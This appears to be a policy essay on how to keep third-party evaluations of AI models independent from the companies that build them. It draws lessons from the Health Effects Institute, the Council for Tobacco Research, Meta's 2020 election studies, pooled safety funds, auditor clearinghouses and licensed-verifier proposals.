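An entry in ClinicalTrials.gov gives a study's purpose, design, eligibility rules, locations, and main and secondary outcomes. An equivalent entry for a test of whether an AI model can carry out cyberattacks would give the exact model version, the tasks, the number of attempts at each, the supporting software and the computing budget. The evaluator would also state which score would count as dangerous and what the developer may remove from the report. After the test, the evaluator would add the result, or its reason for stopping.

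Suppose an evaluator registers a rule that a model needs stronger safeguards if it solves more than half of the tasks, and the model solves 55%. The evaluator might then argue that only the hardest tasks matter, and that the model solved none of them. The argument could be good, but readers of the register would know that the evaluator thought of it after seeing the score.

The main practical problem with registering evaluations is secrecy, because a public entry could reveal an unreleased model or spoil the test questions. The evaluator could leave a sealed copy of the plan with a third party and publish only its cryptographic hash, which would expose any later change. The third party would make the plan public on a fixed date, so even if the developer had blocked the report, people would know that an evaluation had taken place. The evaluator would still need a contract that allowed registration,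 and the developer could refuse to sign one.

Registration would suit repeated measurements better than open-ended investigations. METR's staff could hardly have listed in advance everything they might learn from weeks of interviews at Anthropic. But they could have registered their method for calculating how fast Anthropic's models were improving, since the result depended heavily on the method.

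### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Boston, has studied the health effects of air pollution since 1980. It typically receives balanced funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the world's vehicle makers, according to its *HEI Sponsors*. Car makers can lose money if a study finds that exhaust kills people, while the EPA needs such studies to justify its rules. Each side therefore has a reason to stop the other from controlling the research.

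A committee of outside scientists, rather than either side, selects the research projects. A second committee, which had no part in the selection, reviews the results and publishes its comments with them. The EPA grant record *Extended Follow-Up and Spatial Analysis of the American Cancer Society Study* states that the agency funds the institute as a whole and does not fund or set up its individual studies.

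The institute's best-known test came from the Harvard Six Cities study. Harvard researchers had followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. Krewski, Burnett and colleagues (2005) write in *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study, Part I* that the finding played a critical role in the national limit on fine particles, so the agency, industry and campaign groups all called for an independent reanalysis. The Harvard team had promised participants confidentiality and would not publish the raw data, but it gave the institute's team access to it.

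In the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*, Daniel Krewski's team checked a sample of the original data for errors and recalculated the published results. It then tried different statistical models and looked for other explanations, such as climate, poverty and other pollutants. It did the same for a larger study by the American Cancer Society. The team largely confirmed the original findings, but also found that pollution posed less risk to better-educated people and that sulphur dioxide was linked to deaths.

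This is good evidence that the design can work, because a body that got much of its money from car makers confirmed a result that was expensive for them. But it is only one case, and nobody appears to have compared the institute's studies as a group with similar studies that had other funders.

The process was also slow. The agency set the particle limit in 1997, but the reanalysis did not come out until July 2000. A test of an AI model would be useless after such a delay. The institute also depends on money from both of its main funders, so a government hostile to pollution rules could weaken the institute by withholding its share.

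### The Council for Tobacco Research

The Council for Tobacco Research also pooled money from several companies and had a board of respected outside scientists. American cigarette makers announced its predecessor in newspaper advertisements in January 1954, promising independent research into smoking and health. Over four decades it gave hundreds of millions of dollars to scientists, many at leading universities. Much of their work was sound, and they could publish it.

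All the Council's funders sold cigarettes, however. They competed for smokers, but they all gained if the public doubted that smoking caused cancer. Many grants went to basic disease research that did not directly test the harm from cigarettes. The companies could then point to this research as a sign that the question was still open, even if the grant recipients were completely honest.

Some of the money also went to "special projects", which industry lawyers chose without the scientific board's review. These projects often supported scientists who could help the companies in court or before Congress. The Council closed under a 1998 settlement between the companies and American states. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking, partly through the Council.

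| Design choice | Health Effects Institute | Council for Tobacco Research |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | Government and car makers | Cigarette makers |
| What the funders wanted | Often opposite results | The same result |
| Who chose the projects | Outside scientists | Outside scientists for ordinary grants, industry lawyers for special projects |
| Main question | Whether the sponsors' products did harm | Often something else |

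Adding sponsors to a pooled fund protects it from their influence only if they want different answers. Ten more tobacco companies would not have made the Council for Tobacco Research more independent, because they would have wanted the same answers as its existing sponsors.

### Michael Wagner's view of the Meta studies

Meta let an independent observer watch its studies of the 2020 US election as they happened. Two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, chose 15 other academics to work with Meta's researchers, Tech Policy Press reported. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison joined as rapporteur, with the job of reporting publicly on the process. He attended 350 online meetings, spent more than 500 hours observing the project in total, and read emails, drafts and governing documents. He described what he saw in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020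 US Election Research Partnership*.

Meta paid for the research, but the outside academics took no money from the company. They had the final say over the design, the analysis and the wording of the papers. They also registered their plans. Facebook (2020) had said this would let people check that nobody hid results. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the findings until a few weeks before publication. Meta could still refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the academics design and test new Facebook features.

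The academics never held the raw data. They could have had it by becoming temporary Meta employees, but refused in order to stay independent. Instead, they checked the code and watched Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen. METR's team at Anthropic, by contrast, accepted the company's equipment and desks in return for closer access.

Wagner also noticed things that the papers did not show. One group of academics asked for data on who followed whom and did not get it. After a journal accepted their paper, a Meta researcher told them that the company could have supplied network data and that another team on the project was already using some. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably not volunteer anything more.

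Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers suggested starting with experiments that changed people's feeds or took people off the platforms, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to find large effects. There was an innocent reason for this order, since experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that need several sources of data, and the academics agreed to it. The first four papers led to headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation.

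Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the project as a model. He called the arrangement "independence by permission", which he said "is not independent at all" (*Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, Times Higher Education, 2023).

The academics controlled the papers but not Meta's publicity. Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, wanted to release a statement about the results before the papers were published. Meta delayed the statement after the academics objected, but when it appeared, the journal *Science* disputed Clegg's interpretation. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) also quoted Wagner, as the independent observer, on the finding that changes to the feed had not reduced polarisation. A company can therefore gain credibility by quoting an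 observer who has criticised its methods.

An observer can also miss things that the company does outside the study. A later letter in *Science* raised concerns about emergency measures that Meta had used around the election to limit untrustworthy news. If those measures temporarily improved the normal feed, an experiment comparing it with another feed would make Meta's algorithm look better than it usually is. Tech Policy Press argued that Meta should not get to decide when, and to whom, it discloses such measures.

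An observer would still have been useful during METR's assessment of Anthropic. Someone who saw each redaction request and the reason given for it could have told the public, without revealing any secrets, whether Anthropic's reasons changed as the findings became clearer.

### Pooled funds for AI safety

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. The companies and several philanthropists provided more than $10 million in initial funding for outside research. A separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. When Meridian closed in 2025, the Forum took over managing the fund, which removed a barrier between the companies and the researchers they funded.

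The fund's main advantage is that it keeps researchers from depending on any one company. If a grant recipient finds a flaw in one company's model, the others may not mind. But a finding that all their models share some danger could lead to rules that cost every company money, so the fund's corporate backers have a common interest on that kind of question, as the tobacco companies did. This is a reason to return the fund's management to somebody outside the industry, though it doesn't mean the AI companies are acting in bad faith, and the fund's philanthropic donors may want different answers.

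The fund is also small. Its starting money was about 1% of what Anthropic expects to spend on Accenture's evaluations over five years.

Governments can run a pooled fund instead. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025, with £15 million in support from governments, foundations and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI later added about $7.5 million and said the money would fund more of the projects already vetted, without affecting the selection. A company that pays only after others have picked the projects has little chance to favour researchers whose methods suit it.

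This is closer to the design of the Health Effects Institute, although a government's interests do not always oppose those of the companies. Britain wants AI companies to invest there, and the institute that runs the project relies on the same companies to let it test their models.

### Who assigns the evaluator

Grants pay for research that scientists propose, but when a particular company's model needs checking, the company usually chooses the evaluator. A Frontier Model Forum report on its members' practices describes developers engaging outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and the developers decide what those times and depths are.

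The White House accord of September 2026 hasn't changed this. Six AI companies signed it voluntarily (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It calls for outside assessments but, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, does not define who may carry them out or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave both matters undefined.

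The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to AI companies. Companies that opted in would pay a fee to finance the system. Because companies could not choose their auditors, auditors would have less reason to please them in the hope of more work.

Suppose five auditors have a 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 20% chance, respectively, of reporting a certain serious flaw. A company that knows this can hire the fifth and face a 20% chance that the flaw is reported. If the clearinghouse assigned auditors at random, the chance would be 64%, even if no auditor changed its methods.

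An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the idea. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that others would repeat some of their measurements. They were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories then cut their pollution.

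The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the random assignment achieved by itself. Repeat measurements are also easier for smoke than for AI safety, because inspectors agree on how to measure smoke. An AI clearinghouse without repeat tests would leave out part of what worked in Gujarat.

The opt-in fee is the proposal's weakest point. A company that expected a bad result could stay out. If a large member left after a critical report, the others would have to pay more or the clearinghouse would have to do less. A compulsory fee would fix this, but it would need a law. According to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, which could affect a clearinghouse under government oversight.

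Central funding could also replace some of the help that evaluators now get from the companies they assess. According to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), OpenAI paid for the model use in METR's inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face, which cost $400,000.

### Licensed verifiers and frontier AI auditing

A competing proposal would have a government license private verifiers and let companies choose among them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* supports the idea and describes a competitive market in which companies opt in to earn public trust and legal clarity. California's legislature passed a bill along these lines, SB 813, in 2026. Competition could make verifiers cheaper and more skilled, but companies might prefer whichever verifier was easiest to satisfy. The licensing body would have to catch lenient verifiers, whereas random assignment would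 make leniency less profitable.

A draft bill in the US House of Representatives would require large AI developers to hire a licensed verifier, which would report its audit to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Each company could still choose its verifier but could not keep a bad audit from the government. The office currently tests models only if companies volunteer them, and it cannot block a release, The Next Web reported.

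In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues set out a fuller system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would examine a whole company, including models it uses only internally, and would need deep access to confidential information. The paper defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any important deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so even in a good audit, auditors must for now take some of what a company says on trust.

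To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want a cooling-off period when people move between AI companies and auditors in either direction, which AEF-1 does not require. They call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

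A company could correct factual errors in a draft. Its board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report, while the public might get only a summary or redacted version. Under this arrangement, Anthropic could still have removed evidence from METR's public assessment, but an official might have been able to read what it removed. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, some of which would gain work if companies adopted the system.

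| Arrangement | Who picks the researcher or evaluator | Who pays | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | The companies' association | AI companies and philanthropists | No known company veto |
| Alignment Project | A government institute | Governments, foundations and companies | No known company veto |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | Would depend on the clearinghouse's rules |
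| House draft bill | The company, from a licensed list | Probably the company | The company could not stop the report to the government |
| Frontier AI auditing | Probably the company, on standard terms | Undecided | The company could limit the public version, but not its board's copy |

### Overseeing the auditors

Both the clearinghouse and the licensing proposals need someone to assess the auditors' quality. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that inspects American financial auditors. The AI body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

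The accounting board must inspect the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and publish a report on each inspection. That is far more scrutiny than any AI evaluator gets. Yet an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), which covers company law, gives reason to suspect that the board is under pressure to overlook problems at the largest firms.

An overseer of AI auditors could come under similar pressure much sooner, because few groups have the skills to test the most advanced models. If three groups were qualified to assess a new model and one did careless work, withdrawing its accreditation would leave two to do all the testing. The overseer might only give it a warning, unless someone had already paid to train a fourth group.
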